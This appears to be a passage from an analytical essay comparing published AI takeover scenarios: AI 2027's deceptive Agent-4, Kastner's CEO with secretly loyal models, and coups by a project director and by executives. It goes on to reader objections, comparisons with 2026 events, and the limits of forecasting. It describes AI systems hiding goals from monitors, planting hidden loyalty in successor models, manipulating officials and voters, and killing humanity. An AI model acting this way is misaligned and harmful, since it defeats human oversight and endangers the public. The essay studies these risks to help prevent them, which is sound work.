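OpenBrain uses its lead mainly to do more AI research. By June 2027 its algorithms are improving ten times as fast as they would without AI, so a three-month lead represents as much algorithmic progress as 30 months of work without AI. In July it releases a cheaper, weaker version of Agent-3, after American competitors have released models close in capability to the one OpenBrain had in January.

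In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo warning that the newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign allies protest, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The plot then splits:

- **Race.** The committee lets the work continue. The AI persuades people to use it throughout the government and the armed forces, and once it has enough robots it kills everyone with a biological weapon.
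- **Slowdown.** The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, as AI 2027 describes in the opening of this ending. Outside researchers question separate copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting each other and shut the model down. OpenBrain later builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, which mostly uses its power well.

The leak in AI 2027 succeeds in both endings, but the public still doesn't get to decide what happens. In the slowdown ending, the AI's plan fails, but the committee has power over humanity's future. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't endorse many of the choices made in either ending.

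### A chief executive's secret

Their organisation also published a scenario in October 2025 in which one person takes control. Alex Kastner wrote it, under the title AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. He states four assumptions:

1. Developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend.
2. Checking which goals an AI system has remains harder, so nobody catches the plot.
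3. One company and one country have a commanding lead.
4. The company's chief executive wants power and takes the opportunity.

Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, because it is hard to give an AI the right goals without being able to check them. He adds that safety researchers tend to doubt the first assumption.

In one scenario, the chief executive of OpenBrain fears that the government will take over his company. He has private access to a model that never refuses a request and keeps no record of their conversations, and in August 2027 he tells it to make the company's future models secretly loyal to him. He tells a few compliant employees that he is investigating spies, and they give the model the access it needs. The government soon puts a committee in charge and removes his special access, but the next model is already loyal to him.

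By early 2028, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals. The government merges the rivals' projects into OpenBrain's on the advice of the AI and the committee. The rival chief executives are suspicious and insist on testing the model, but it passes. The AI then improves the public image of OpenBrain's chief executive and quietly undermines his opponents. One of his allies wins the 2028 presidential election, and the chief executive gradually becomes the real ruler behind the president.

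The plan is weakest when he asks employees for access. It could have failed if one of them had asked the board whether there was an investigation, or if company rules had required several people to approve the request. Kastner recommends monitoring everyone at the company, including its leaders, and holding internal models to the same published rules as public ones. He thinks a government that took the danger seriously could prevent this kind of takeover, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing harmful goals of its own.

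The members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator, assuming AI systems don't take over themselves. Someone who sees a 40% chance of an AI takeover would multiply both figures by 0.6, for an overall chance of 1.2% to 12%. The 2% to 20% range covers different people's guesses, so it isn't a confidence interval. It includes every way a chief executive might become a dictator using AI, and would be higher if it also counted small groups taking power.

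### Shorter cases in the two reports

In a brief story in their report on coups, Davidson and colleagues imagine the US government merging advanced AI development into one project in 2030. The lead belongs to the state, but the project's director takes control of it by gradually replacing the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then has these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including those that run military robots. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director sends robots to surround the White House.

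Stix and colleagues describe outcomes more than characters, such as the executives' coup that follows a hidden speed-up in research.

| Scenario | Lead | Channels | Who is deceived | What exposure could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega Team | Very large, with no close rivals | Online tasks, media, patents, elections | Colleagues, employees, voters, governments | Someone finds that the film studios are fake |
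| AI 2027 | Three to nine months over other companies | AI research, then use by the government and armed forces | The public and allies, then the company itself | Researchers prove that Agent-4 is disloyal |
| Kastner's chief executive | Three to six months over US rivals | Secretly loyal AI, a merger of rivals, publicity | His employees, officials, rivals, voters | An employee questions his request for access |
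| Davidson and colleagues' director | Far ahead of everyone | Secretly loyal AI, military robots | The armed forces and outside testers | A test finds the loyalty before the army uses the robots |
| Stix and colleagues' executives | Grows without outsiders noticing | AI research, then a coup | Regulators and the public | Regulators learn how fast the research is going |

All of these plots depend on AI that is far better than people at important kinds of work, and most also need it to be good at persuasion or politics. None of them depends on stock market profits.

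### What readers objected to

One reader of Kastner's scenario argued that it is hard to shift a lot of power without the people losing it noticing. The reader doubted, for example, that TikTok could ever have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in office by adjusting what its users saw. On this view, subtle manipulation could multiply the chief executive's odds of becoming a dictator by at most about ten. That would raise a 0.1% chance to about 1% and a 10% chance to about 53%, but a chief executive who started at 10% would already be dangerous without a secretly loyal AI.

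Kastner replied that the AI could influence people all over the internet and adapt its approach to each of them. The chief executive would also start out famous and powerful, and could take credit for the AI's benefits. After learning that AI 2027's supporting forecasts rate the AI as "wildly superhuman" at politics, the reader agreed that an AI with such skills would probably succeed. They still disagreed about an AI that was only as good as the best human politicians but had detailed knowledge of everyone involved. Kastner thought it would already have a good chance, while the reader thought it would have to act more openly and risk getting caught.

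Existing experiments give Kastner only limited support, because the effects of AI persuasion fade and nobody has tested it on officials. Another reader similarly argued that research on nudging large groups doesn't show that an AI could get a particular person to do a particular thing.

Another objection is that the AI may not be loyal. A model that has learned to hide one goal from its monitors and pass it on to its successor could do the same with goals of its own. Kastner partly concedes this in his scenario. A loyal AI helping the chief executive would look the same from outside as a disloyal AI using him, and Kastner suggests that this risk might deter people from trying.

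A commenter on the AI Futures Project's website asked why the scenario ruled out cooperation with China, since both countries would lose from a reckless race. The reply was that leaders would probably underestimate the danger, expect to win or distrust the other side, but that the project was working on a plan for cooperation. In July 2026 Axios' *First look* (2026) described an essay by a group that apparently includes Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors. The essay calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. It argues that this would reduce several dangers, including the concentration of AI power in a few companies and countries.

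### How events have compared

The research speed-up in AI 2027 looks fairly close to reality so far. In the scenario, Agent-2 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve three times as fast in January 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors attribute about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, so overall progress would be about twice as fast ($(3+1)/2$). METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was 1.9 times. The comparison is rough because METR compared benchmark scores with an earlier period when AI was already helping, and its figure doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from AI.

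Developers have also withheld models, as the scenario predicted. Anthropic began holding Mythos back in February 2026, 11 months before OpenBrain withholds Agent-2.

Real developers have publicised models they were holding back, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did with its mathematics model. Anthropic also let the AI Security Institute test Mythos, whereas the fictional OpenBrain withholds information from the same institute.

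This openness doesn't rule out secret uses, because a developer that had used a model to gain power and successfully hidden it would not appear in the public record. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that developers often benefit from publicity, but weaker evidence that none of them has a secret project.

Real leads also seem to have been shorter than Kastner's plot requires. His fictional developer, OpenBrain, stays three to six months ahead of its rivals. Developers have typically held first place on Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, though the index leaves out unreleased models.

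### What a scenario can establish

A detailed scenario can show whether the steps of a plot fit together, and where they don't. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that making AI 2027 concrete helped them notice questions they had missed. Even if the scenarios never happen, a regulator could learn from AI 2027 to check how a developer defines "deployment", and a company's board could learn from Kastner to check who can switch off its monitoring.

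A scenario can't show that its plot is likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations than to a break in relations for any reason. The first can't be more probable, because the second includes it. Adding the invasion made the story more convincing even though it made it less probable.

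If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have, the whole plot has about an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$). But a plotter whose first method fails may have another. Kastner suggests alternatives for several of his steps, such as buying up the supply of new chips instead of having the government merge the rival companies. If every step had two independent methods, each with an 80% chance, the plot's chance would rise to about 66% ($0.96^{10}$). Real alternatives would raise it less, because a leak that ruined one would probably ruin the others. The chance of one exact plot is still a poor guide to the chance of its outcome.

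Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario in August 2021. His co-authors say he got many things wrong in it but correctly predicted US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. That record is some reason to take his forecasts of technology seriously. It is much less reason to trust his forecasts of how boards, soldiers and voters would react to an attempt to seize power, which nobody has been able to test in the same way.

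Commenters on the AI Futures Project's website asked for other versions of Kastner's story, including one with two or three equally capable companies and one in which an executive has privileged access to a model that has no hidden loyalty. Those versions would be closer to the position of today's developers and would depend more on ordinary things such as money, contracts and lobbying, for which there is already some evidence.
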